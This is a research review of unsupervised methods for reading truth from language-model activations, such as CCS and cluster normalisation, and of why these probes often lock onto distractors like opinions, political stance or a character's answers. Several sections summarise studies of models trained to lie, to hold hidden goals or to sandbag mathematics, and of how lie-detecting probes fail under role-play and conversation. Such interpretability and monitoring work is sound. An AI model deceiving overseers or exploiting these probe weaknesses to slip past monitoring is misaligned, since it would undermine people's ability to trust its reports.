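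In the experiment most like probing, Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of a network that had already learned an easy and a hard feature perfectly. The new labels depended equally on both features. When each feature was only weakly related to the label, the classifiers used them about equally, but when both were strongly related to it, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Lampinen and colleagues also tested such a network after keeping only the top principal components of its activations. The network could output the easy feature from two components but needed at least four for the hard one.

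Frequency, as well as simplicity, affected how much variance a feature took up. Features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network learned both perfectly. If language models behave the same way, an opinion could be more salient than a rarer correct one simply because it is common in their training text. *Representation biases* cites evidence of similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data, but the networks in the controlled experiments were small, and the language models in the other studies date from 2020 or earlier.

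### Predictions for unsupervised probes

Almost all of this evidence comes from learners that receive labels or rewards. Labels can push a learner towards a harder feature by supplying counterexamples to the easy one. CCS gets no such counterexamples if both features take opposite values within every pair. This is most like the experiments in which the target and the spurious feature always occurred together, where the relative ease of the features largely determined which one the learner used. The supervised results therefore suggest that CCS will tend to find truth when truth is easier to read from the pair differences than the distractor is, and the distractor otherwise. They also suggest that if CCS finds the distractor, adding more pairs of the same kind will not correct this.

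The top principal component is by definition the direction of greatest variance, and the confidence term can also push CCS strongly toward high-variance directions. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with that term alone, the probes had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.01.

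Variance alone would have given the wrong prediction for CCS at the full stop after the answer. Description length might have given the right one, but nobody seems to have checked.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how easily competing features can be extracted and then predicted which one an unsupervised probe would find. Schouten and Bloem come closest, but they compared the probes with the principal components after training. Marks's measurements of principal components did not involve unsupervised probes.

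Researchers could run such a study on datasets labeled for both truth and a rival feature. They could use half of the questions to measure each feature's share of variance and description length in the pair differences, and record which feature they expect CCS to find in each dataset. They could then train CCS on the other half from many random starts. The most informative datasets would be the ones where truth is harder to extract than its rival. Datasets where variance and description length rank the two features differently would show which sense of "easy" matters for CCS.

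### Why meaningful features can be easy to extract

Features that are easy to extract need not be superficial, so probes could find semantic content even if ease of extraction predicted every result. A model may make a proposition easy to decode because the model uses it. When Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to report one feature, that feature became easier to decode than before training, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and unused features generally became harder to decode. Their networks were initially biased towards colour, but training on shape made shape highly decodable.

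Training on text can have a similar effect on grammar. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) gave versions of RoBERTa ambiguous examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. The models learned to represent grammatical features early, but needed far more training text before they tended to generalise by the grammatical rule. Lovering and colleagues also found pairs of features in which the grammatical one was easier to extract than the superficial one. For these pairs, the models learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

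A defender of CCS can therefore accept that the probe finds the easiest feature and argue that training on large amounts of text makes truth easy to extract. The measures above could test this claim for particular models and questions. The claim would also explain why a probe succeeds on one dataset and fails on another, which is harder to explain if the probe finds truth because of the logic of negation.

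Inferring that a model uses a feature because it is easy to extract is less secure than the reverse inference, since a probe can read features that the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) analyses ordinary least-squares probes, which fit labels without any penalty on large weights. Along each principal component, such a probe's weight is the covariance between the activations and the label, divided by the variance of the activations. A component with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 10. The probe's direction may therefore lie mostly along components where the activations hardly vary, and changing the activations along that direction is then a poor way to change what the model does. CCS may be less prone to this error. Its tendency to find high-variance directions makes it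 vulnerable to salient distractors, but could also make it less likely to pick up faint patterns that play no part in the model's computation.

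## Tests in which two meaningful answers compete

Training on text may make truth easy to extract, but it can do the same for other things a sentence conveys, such as its politics or tone. A probe might then find semantic content and still give the wrong answers. Canavan and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained only to predict text. They compared CCS and the top principal component with probes trained on labels from an easier task, and with methods that ask the model directly.

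### A professor's opinion, extra punctuation and changed tense

The first tests used GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. The two halves of each contrast pair ended in "True" and "False". Canavan and colleagues picked one solution at random and gave it a distinguishing feature. In one version, the prompt included a statement that a professor had reached the same final answer. In another, the solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In a third, it was written in the past or future tense instead of the present.

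The professor's opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Most methods stayed within five points of their original accuracy when punctuation was added, and within two when the tense was changed.

The punctuation was the most superficial distractor but not the worst one, so "easy to extract" does not mean "superficial". A probe can detect exclamation marks without any information about the mathematics, but the professor's agreement depends on how a number in the prompt relates to the results of two solutions.

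One weakness of this comparison is that a professor's opinion is also evidence about the answer. Llama 3.1 8B had to judge the solutions without writing out its reasoning, and when it could not determine which was right, siding with the professor was sensible. The prompt did not reveal that the professor was right only half the time. A probe that faithfully read the model's best guess would therefore have lost accuracy too. Punctuation and tense are not evidence about the answer, so the three features differ in relevance as well as in meaning. Replacing the professor with someone who picks answers at random would show how much of the effect was reasonable deference.

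The professor's influence was probably only partial. A method that always followed the professor's opinion would score about 50%, while one that was otherwise 80% accurate but followed it on a third of the questions would score about 70%. On Chinchilla, by contrast, the unsupervised probes had predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the sentiment.

### Asking for facts and getting politics

The next test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues followed each statement with one of two claims, that it was left-wing or that it was factually correct, and again completed the text with "True" or "False".

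Every method's predictions matched the stance labels better than the correctness labels when the prompt asked about stance, and the same was true of nearly every method when the prompt asked about correctness.

This is the most direct test of whether a method responds to the meaning of the contrast pair. If a statement is left-wing and false, "true" is the right answer to the claim that it is left-wing and the wrong answer to the claim that it is correct. A probe that tracked the truth of the completed claim would have to answer differently under the two prompts, even though the political statement is the same. As with sentiment in COPA, the probes found semantic content, but not the content specified in the prompt.

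Canavan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments from news sites. One prompt contained the claim that a comment was toxic, and the other contained the claim that it was sexually explicit. Even with the prompt about sexual explicitness, the predictions of nearly every method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

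Each dataset had one exception. On LIAR, weighted combinations of many principal components matched correctness better than stance when the model was prompted for correctness, but they did not help on Civil Comments. On Civil Comments, the exception was bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some examples, those labeled examples are added to the next prompt, and the process repeats. That method returned stance on LIAR.

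Methods other than CCS failed too. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, a task with no political content, also tracked stance. So did the method that asked the model directly and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False". The CCS loss therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A model trained only to predict text may barely respond to a change in the wording of the claim, in which case no method that reads its activations or outputs could detect the change well.

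Canavan and colleagues attribute the results to salience, which they did not measure separately, but at least two other explanations are possible for LIAR.

Stance may have prevailed because the model contained little information about whether the claims were correct. Checking a politician's claim often requires details of budgets or voting records, and an 8-billion-parameter model may contain few of them. The success of the combined principal components suggests that the activations held some information about correctness, but doesn't show how much. Missing knowledge is a less plausible explanation for the Civil Comments result, since recognising sexual content takes no obscure knowledge. But that result is also weaker, because a sexually explicit comment can be toxic as well.

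The model may also have represented left-wing statements as true. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues describe a separate test of the larger Llama 3.1 70B on a mixture of mathematics and political opinions, in which bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. If the smaller model has the same tendency, a probe that accurately read what the model represents as true would classify statements by political stance, and the test would count this as a failure even though the probe had correctly detected the model's bias. Ruling this out would require knowing which statements the model represents as true, not only how the fact-checkers rated them.

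### Models trained to answer wrongly for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, dealt with this problem by building models with two known answers. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a specific wrong rule when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

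Bob's mistakes are systematic. In addition problems, he accepts a result if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78. He judges a review by whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words, and whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether its longitude is above zero. Whenever Alice and Bob disagree, researchers can see whether a probe gives her answer or his.

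In the main experiments, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. During training, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give. On Bob's prompts the two differed, so a probe's predictions could match either the truth or the model's output. In a harder version, they trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

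They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, and expressed it as the share of a gap:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to give correct answers in Alice's prompts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling averaged 0.87. The best supervised probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

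| Probe | Alice's questions → Bob's | Alice's easy questions → Bob's hard ones | All questions → Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, contrast pairs | 89% | 75% | – |
| Difference between averages, contrast pairs | 85% | 72% | – |
| Logistic regression, question only | 81% | 68% | – |
| CCS | 66% | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | 66% | 54% | 36% |

The first two columns favour the semantic explanation. Although the models were giving Bob's wrong answers, the probes mostly continued to report the right ones, including the two probes that had learned without labels. (Labels did decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true".)

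The answer a probe gives depends on the layer. For each probe, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where it came close to its best performance on the kind of questions it was trained on. Probes in the middle layers usually gave Alice's answer. In later layers, supervised probes sometimes gave Bob's instead, even though the truth could still be decoded. A supervised probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap.

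CCS and the top principal component rarely switched to Bob's answers. Their performance on Bob's hard questions was largely predictable from their performance on Alice's easy ones, which was much less true of the supervised probes. Mallen and colleagues regard this predictability as the main advantage of the unsupervised methods. Someone who can check the easy questions can use it to estimate how far to trust the probe elsewhere. But these results are weak evidence that the unsupervised methods find the truth because of the logic of negation, since a slight majority of random directions also continued to match the truth when the prompt changed from Alice to Bob.

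On three of the datasets, the models evidently went on representing the right answer even though they didn't need it to work out Bob's. Bob's rules for reviews and hemispheres don't depend on the right answer, and neither does his rule for whether one sentence follows from another, which only looks for words such as "not" and "never". Logistic regression on contrast pairs, trained on Alice's questions and tested on Bob's, still recovered 92%, 91% and 98% of the gap on these three datasets. CCS was less consistent, with 94%, 50% and 67%. In arithmetic, the right answer quite likely persists only because the model needs it, since Bob's answer is the true sum with its first digit raised.

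### Adding Bob's questions to the training set

In the experiments that trained only on Alice's questions, Bob's answers could not compete with Alice's during training. The last column of the table gives the results when the two did compete, because the unsupervised probes trained on all the questions, with both names. This is also how people would want to use such methods. The share recovered by CCS fell from 54% to 15%, and the share recovered by the top principal component fell from 54% to 36%. The average AUROC of CCS fell from about 0.71 to 0.58.

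These averages don't show whether the probes had switched to Bob's answers or found nothing. The average floor of 0.53 is so close to 0.5 that a probe for Bob's answers and a useless probe would score nearly the same. Subtraction is more informative because its floor was 0.37 and its ceiling 0.90. CCS recovered 59% of that gap after training on Alice's easy questions and 10% after training on everything, which corresponds to a fall in AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.42. A useless probe would score 0.5, so the CCS probe trained on everything matched Bob's answers more than Alice's. On squaring, however, CCS recovered nearly the same share after either kind of training, 68% and 69%.

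The easiest-feature explanation would predict this decline. The correct answer, Bob's answer and the current character's answer can all satisfy the CCS loss. Supervised probes had shown that the models represented the correct answer linearly, but CCS often missed it when the training questions contained a competing answer.

This verdict is too harsh for some of the prompts. Four of the 12 datasets contain questions about what the character thinks, such as one that begins "Does Bob think that" and names a city that may be in the northern hemisphere. If Bob is wrong about the city, the correct answer matches his mistaken belief, but the experiment counts that answer as an error, much as in the earlier test where Alice avoids the word "company". The subtraction prompts aren't ambiguous in the same way, since they give an equation followed by the character's name and "True" or "False".

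The results of the unsupervised methods depended heavily on the format of the prompts. Mallen and colleagues repeated the tests on Mistral 7B with a mixture of at least ten differently worded prompts per dataset, and then with varied prompts that all ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?"

| Probe and training questions | One format | Mixed formats | Mixed, with the same final question |
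|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs, Alice's easy ones | 87% | 83% | 65% |
| CCS, Alice's easy ones | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| CCS, all | 23% | −5% | 39% |
| Top principal component, all | 35% | −5% | 67% |

Mixing the formats barely affected logistic regression but left CCS at the floor. Different wordings add variation unrelated to the answer, and a method without labels has no basis for excluding it. The shared final question recovered much of the lost performance, and for probes trained on all the questions it worked better than a single format. This suggests that asking about factual correctness can make the truth easier to extract when the model has learned it. The LIAR prompt also mentioned factual correctness, but most methods still found political stance.

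### Lies for a reward and answers in character

Later studies of models that state falsehoods have mostly used supervised probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) explains why labels may not be enough if they come only from situations in which a model is honest. In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B was rewarded for telling an ally a secret number, either 0 or 1, and telling a rival the opposite number. With allies, the true number and the rewarded answer are identical, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

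At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, so it ranked the cases almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the truth, although the first score alone might have suggested otherwise. As in the quirky models, the ally-trained probe tracked the truth in earlier layers and reversed only in later ones.

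The comparison is not quite fair, since the second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. The prompt also stated the number, so the probe may have detected a copy of it rather than something the model had inferred. But the argument about identical labels is still sound, and it implies a problem for CCS. Training on both allies and rivals helped the supervised probe because the labels marked which of the two answers was true. CCS could train on the same mixture, but without labels it would have no way to identify the second answer as the wrong target.

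Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of probes that learn without truth labels, in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They told models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer, and asked each character about 100 questions on which its beliefs conflict with reality. They kept only questions that the same model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant, so the model probably knew the facts.

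In the first version of the test, true answers followed the assistant's instructions and false ones followed the character's. A probe could do well by detecting the instructions alone. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same character's instructions. Three further tests set truth against one particular rival:

- Likelihood: the prompt contains earlier questions with wrong answers, which makes another wrong answer more probable.
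- A character's belief: the prompt gives the character a private false belief, for instance that 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to express it.
- Obedience: the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the incorrect one follows it. For 7 + 6 with an instruction to use square brackets, the options are "(13)" and "[11]".

They tested eight existing probes, none of them CCS. Three were directions computed from differences between activations, rather than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One of these was the top principal component of the differences between activations after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful. The other two each came from a single contrast pair, a "yes" and a "no" to one question. For one probe the question was whether the model is a helpful AI, and for the other it was whether the model is being deceptive. The table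 gives their AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B and those of a new supervised probe.

| Probe | Same character's instructions | Likelihood | Character's belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New supervised probe | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

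The first two probes perfectly separated the truth from the character's private belief, but almost always scored an obedient wrong answer above a disobedient right one. The third did the reverse on both tests. Its inventors had set its direction opposite to the intuitive one because they found that it worked better that way.

These results are some evidence against simulated beliefs being the competing feature most likely to mislead a probe. For the first two probes, whether the model had followed instructions competed more strongly. This makes sense because honesty and obedience usually go together in a model trained to be helpful. However, a belief that the prompt only attributes to someone may be easier to ignore than one the model is acting out.

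The new probe learned from labelled statements that included cases in which the instructions demanded a false answer, so its perfect score on obedience is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more informative, since it had not trained on them. The probe could still read the truth while the model played a flat-earther, so the absence of the truth does not explain why the other probes failed.

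Another role-playing study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), found a separate direction for what people of a given period believed. A probe that distinguished falsehoods those people believed from falsehoods they did not was nearly at right angles to a probe for truth. Farquhar and colleagues had feared this kind of structure, a feature that represents someone's view and is distinct from the truth. The study did not test whether an unsupervised method would find this direction.

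### Whether trained conflicts resemble natural ones

Fine-tuning gives researchers two known answers, but the model may not believe one while stating the other, because the training might change the belief itself. *Believe It or Not* (2025) implanted false facts by training models on invented documents that presented them as true. Some of these facts then passed as genuine knowledge, even according to probes trained to tell the two apart. Smith and colleagues add that checking whether such training has worked is essentially the same problem as determining what any model believes.

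A fine-tuned model might also produce false answers without representing them as false. This is less of a concern for the quirky models than for most, because supervised probes could still read the correct answer when the models gave Bob's.

The models Cooney and colleagues built come closer to ordinary lying. One reasons that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when it translates her text into French, but denies having any information about her gender when she asks. A supervised probe from earlier work had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these models, where 0.5 is guessing. A new probe, which uses a follow-up question about whether the model lied, reached 0.65. The study's detectors scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on the original models, which lied only because a prompt told them to.

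*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports better results. Its probes were trained on each fine-tuned model's own activations, and four kinds reached median AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.91 on eight models with hidden goals. They scored only 0.60 to 0.64 on a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. AUROC and balanced accuracy are not directly comparable, but the difference between the two studies suggests that fine-tuning can move the signal a probe relies on without removing it. Neither study tested CCS or the top principal component, so we don't know how well unsupervised probes would work on these models.

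The fine-tuning method may also have made the quirky models unusually easy to probe. Mallen and colleagues adjusted only a small number of added weights, which may have left the original representation of the truth intact and added Bob's errors to it. When they retrained all the weights, the average share of the gap recovered by the probes fell only from 56% to 53%, so the fine-tuning method does not seem to explain much. The keyword is a more serious difference from ordinary models, because "Bob" marks exactly when the model should switch. Each model also had only two characters to represent, on one narrow task. Mallen and colleagues think it implausible that an ordinary model keeps every character's knowledge readable in every context.

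Conversations can create a conflict between two answers without any fine-tuning, and probes seem to track the truth less reliably in that case. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* trained supervised probes on Gemma 3 that separated factual from non-factual answers. When a user announced that it was "opposite day", the separation reversed within a few turns. Adding opposite-day examples to the training data produced a more robust probe, but that probe also reversed on questions about consciousness during a long conversation about the model's consciousness. In a scripted debate between two models on the same subject, its readings alternated as the sides took turns. A science-fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, had a much weaker effect.

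The sturdier probe still worked on general facts, and its reversals mainly affected statements about the subject of the conversation. But the reversals appeared as soon as the probe could read factuality, about a third of the way through the network, and persisted through the later layers. Probing the middle layers usually avoided Bob's answers in the quirky models, but no choice of layer avoided the reversals in the conversations as reliably.

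With a deceptive model, the prompts might not even differ in context. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that never tracks the truth but agrees with it on every question that people can check. Its prompts would contain no "Bob", and a probe trained on the checkable questions could learn either the truth or the model's substitute for it. The two would differ only on questions that nobody can check.

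## Attempts to remove the easier feature or add logical constraints

Researchers have tried to repair unsupervised probes by removing the feature that the probe finds instead of truth, or by adding information about truth, such as further logical rules or a few labels. Each repair also tests the two explanations. If a probe finds truth once a salient feature is removed, the salience of that feature was the obstacle. Success because of an added rule would show that the logical relations between sentences can guide the search.

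### Normalising within clusters

Ordinary normalisation removes the answer word but leaves its combinations with other features, which is how "Banana" and "Shed" misled the probes. Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation to remove these combinations before training:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair. The midpoint keeps what the halves share, such as a final "Banana", and cancels most of what differs between them.
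2. Group the midpoints with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that works out the number of groups from the data.
3. Within each group, normalise the "positive" texts and the "negative" texts separately.
4. Train CCS, or compute the top principal component, on the result.

Suppose an activation has value +3 along some direction when exactly one of "Banana" and the negative answer is present, and −3 otherwise. The table shows the values left after subtracting the averages.

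| End of the text | Original value | After ordinary normalisation | After cluster normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| negative, Banana | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| positive, Shed | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| negative, Shed | +3 | +3 | 0 |

The "positive" texts average zero across all the reviews, so ordinary normalisation changes nothing. Among the Banana reviews alone, every "positive" text has the value +3, so subtracting the average leaves zero. This does not remove the truth feature, because each group contains both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so "positive" is true in some pairs and false in others.

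The method could fail if the clusters separated favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. This is possible because both halves of a pair contain the same review, so their midpoint can also reflect its sentiment. "Positive" would then be true throughout one cluster and false throughout the other, and the subtraction would remove the information about which answer is true. The method therefore assumes that the midpoints carry no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues report that this assumption seems to hold in practice but may need more investigation.

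They compared the two kinds of normalisation on Mistral-7B. The first two rows below use film reviews with an added distractor, and the others use CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, without one.

| Questions | CCS, ordinary | CCS, cluster | Top component, ordinary | Top component, cluster | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews with a random word | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
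| Reviews with Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Claims, instruction to avoid myths | 73% | 74% | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Claims, instruction given to Professor Smith | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

The result for random words strongly supports the easiest-feature explanation, because removing the distractor was enough for the probes to find the sentiment, with the reviews and the CCS loss unchanged. The top principal component, which has no explicit consistency loss, improved even more than CCS. It separated Banana reviews from Shed reviews before cluster normalisation, and favourable reviews from unfavourable ones afterwards. Accuracy was still well below that of logistic regression, perhaps because cluster normalisation doesn't remove features that combine the distractor with truth.

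The results with Alice's opinion are harder to explain. If her opinion had been the only obstacle, both methods should have improved substantially, but the top component gained only one point. CCS evidently found something that the top component missed, as it did with activations at the full stop. Cluster normalisation also helped on most of the other five models, though less than with random words. It made the probes worse on Phi-2, and Laurito and colleagues suggest this may be because that model is less capable.

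Cluster normalisation made no difference on the claims, which contained no distractor for it to remove. The instruction to avoid myths raised the top component's accuracy by 13 points, but logistic regression, which is trained on labels, scored 81% with every prompt. The instruction apparently made truth more salient without making it easier for a supervised probe to read.

Laurito and colleagues instead explain the effect of the prompts as a change in whose knowledge the model simulates. They say that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from simulated belief. The method removes features that divide the pairs into groups, and a simulated speaker's beliefs need not divide them. Even if they did, the clusters would not show whose beliefs produced them.

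Canavan and colleagues retested cluster normalisation in 2026 on the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion. It did not appreciably improve either CCS or the top component, perhaps because the distractor took a different form. Alice's opinion was always one of two words, so it could split the reviews into two groups. The professor gave a number that differed from problem to problem, and it had to be compared with both final answers to determine which solution it favoured. The midpoints of such prompts might well group by type of problem, and normalising within those groups would then leave the professor's influence in place.

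If that is right, cluster normalisation should work better on another of Canavan and colleagues' datasets, which mixes mathematics with political opinions. CCS learned to tell those two sources apart, and a difference that large should be easy to cluster. They did not run cluster normalisation on all their datasets, so this prediction remains untested.

### Adding logical rules

Before working on cluster normalisation, Kaarel Hänni proposed a different approach in a framework written for a group that included Laurito. In this approach, a researcher lists some concepts, writes down the relations between them, and searches the model for features that stand in the same relations. This resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method for defining a theory's new terms. In a theory where electrons have charge and cause lightning, "electron" and "charge" mean whatever makes as many of the theory's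 statements true as possible.

CCS is a small example, with truth as the only concept and negation as the main relation. Hänni proposed adding the other rules of logic, or the axioms of probability. For any two statements A and B, for instance, the probabilities should satisfy

p(A) = p(A and B) + p(A and not B)

A probe that returned 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for these three texts would break the rule by 0.2, and a squared penalty would add 0.04 to its loss. A probe that reacted to a random final word would usually break the rule too, but one that tracked a consistent character's beliefs would not.

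Such rules might replace the confidence term. Burns at first doubted that conjunction and disjunction could rule out useless probes without that term, but later decided that the idea had a reasonable chance of working. A probe that always returns 0.5 satisfies the rule for negation but breaks the one above, because 0.5 is not 0.5 + 0.5. For unrelated statements, however, a probe could satisfy both rules by returning 0.5 for every simple statement and 0.25 for every conjunction, which requires detecting only the word "and".

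More rules also require more of the language model. Bao and colleagues point out that a model must judge both statements, interpret the connective and combine the results to represent whether "A and B" is true. Hänni adds that ordinary language blurs the difference between "A and B", "A implies B" and "suppose A; then B". He suggests starting with carefully chosen sentences, such as claims about the heights of famous buildings.

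Hänni's group had run none of these new experiments when it published the framework, and it found a serious problem in one of its own examples, a search for a model's preferences using the axioms of rational choice between gambles. Ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies those axioms, whether the quantity is money paid or people fed. Hänni suggested prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its preferences more salient. This gives the easiest-feature explanation a large role, since salience would determine which of the rankings that satisfy the axioms the search finds.

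*Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (2023) replaces the yes-or-no relation with constraints that any ranking must satisfy. This leaves a similar ambiguity, because a ranking by size, a ranking by price, and the reverse of either can all satisfy the constraints.

*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, 2023) used conjunction to make CCS fully unsupervised. Conjunction can replace the labels that decide which direction of the probe means "true". This is useful in practice, but choosing the direction of a finished probe does not change which feature it has found, so success would not show that logic had helped find the feature.

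The nearest thing to a direct test is VINC-S, because each requirement in its objective has its own adjustable weight. EleutherAI tried many combinations of weights on the quirky models, with probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, the results were:

| Setting | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best settings, all of which reward variance and give no weight to negation | 0.648 |
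| Labels only | 0.63 |
| Variance and negation consistency equally, as in the principal-component method | 0.611 |

Giving more weight to negation consistency made the probes worse, and rewarding agreement between paraphrases helped slightly at most. Rewarding variance helped, although EleutherAI had suspected it would not because there was no principled reason to include it. At the earliest layers where the probes worked well, almost any setting that rewarded variance succeeded.

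This outcome only modestly favours the easiest-feature explanation. The differences are small, and EleutherAI calls the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. Every setting also scored answers by the difference between the two halves of a pair, so the contrast between "Yes" and "No" contributed even when negation consistency had no weight. Because the probes were trained only on Alice's questions, the experiment did not show whether a logical rule could help a probe reject Bob's answers.

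Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use logic after training instead. They train probes with the ordinary CCS loss on 16 models and then check whether the probes treat opposite statements as opposites. Each pair consists of a safe statement, such as "Feminists advocate equality", and a harmful one that contradicts it. Adding "Yes" and "No" to both gives four texts. Their contradiction index is

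p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

If the probe gives the two "Yes" texts scores of 0.92 and 0.14 and the two "No" texts 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.129 + 0.069, or about 0.20. If it classifies both statements as true, with scores of 0.85 and 0.88, the index rises to 0.77.

As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the index by 0.32 on average, while the index differed by 0.07 between pairs made by negation and pairs that included rewordings. The probes were evidently sensitive to more than an extra word.

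That is some evidence for semantic content, but it does not show that the content is truth. Most of the harmful statements are both false and hostile, so a probe for hostility could pass the same checks. The index is also low for a probe that accepts every harmful statement and rejects every safe one. Probes separated safe statements from harmful ones with 75% accuracy at only 28% of the layers in models with at least two billion parameters, and at 1.6% of the layers in smaller models. Sadiekh and colleagues did not try to improve the probe, so their results cannot show whether an added rule would make it find truth.

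### Averaging probes and borrowing easy labels

A method that combines many directions might recover truth if it is present but not the most salient feature. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) combined CCS-style probes according to their confidence and reported large improvements on binary classification, but a probe that tracks a distractor can be just as confident as one that tracks truth.

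Canavan and colleagues tested averages of 128 or 256 directions, either random directions or the leading principal components. One of their two weighting methods, consensus weighting, adds directions one at a time and reverses any that disagrees with the current average on at least half the questions. This keeps the directions from cancelling each other out, but if most of them correlate with a distractor, the average will too.

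The alternative uses labels from an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and gives more weight to directions that do well on it. With the formula that Canavan and colleagues used, a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6. They also trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped that CCS would find the salient features of the hard questions and that the easy labels would exclude the wrong features.

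Only averages of principal components clearly succeeded, and only on the political statements, where they tracked factual correctness. They failed on the reader comments. Correctness may have been spread over less salient directions, which would fit the easiest-feature explanation. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) concludes that averaging helps occasionally but not reliably.

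High-variance directions were useful as well as misleading. Canavan and colleagues rescaled the directions so that those with the most variance would not dominate the average. This lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems that included a professor's opinion. On balance, the high-variance directions must have been a better guide to the right solution than the others, even with a strong distractor in the prompt.

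Training on easy labels alone sometimes worked best. In one task, probes had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones when at least 99% of the training sequences were safe. A probe trained only on the number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same approach reached only 0.67. Comparing numbers has little in common with detecting malicious software, so the larger model probably represents something general about whether an answer is correct. This supports the part of the semantic explanation that such a feature exists, but finding it required labels.

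### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, searches for labels and never reads the activations. It can therefore help show whether these difficulties are specific to probes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* gives each possible set of labels the score

U = α × (sum of log P for every label) − (number of contradictions)

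P is the probability the model assigns to a label when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. A high sum means the labels are mutually predictable. An example of a contradiction is marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct.

Trying every set of labels would take too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and changes other labels if necessary to remove contradictions. It keeps the result if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, which helps it recover from poor initial labels.

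Mutual predictability dominates this score. If the model predicts four labels with probability 0.9 each under one labelling and 0.6 under another, the sums of the natural logarithms are −0.42 and −2.04. With α at its usual starting value of 50, that difference changes the score by 81 points, while a contradiction lowers it by only a point or two. Without the consistency rules, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on judging helpfulness the search almost always gave every example the same label. The rules mainly prevent this collapse, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the method's success to mutual predictability.

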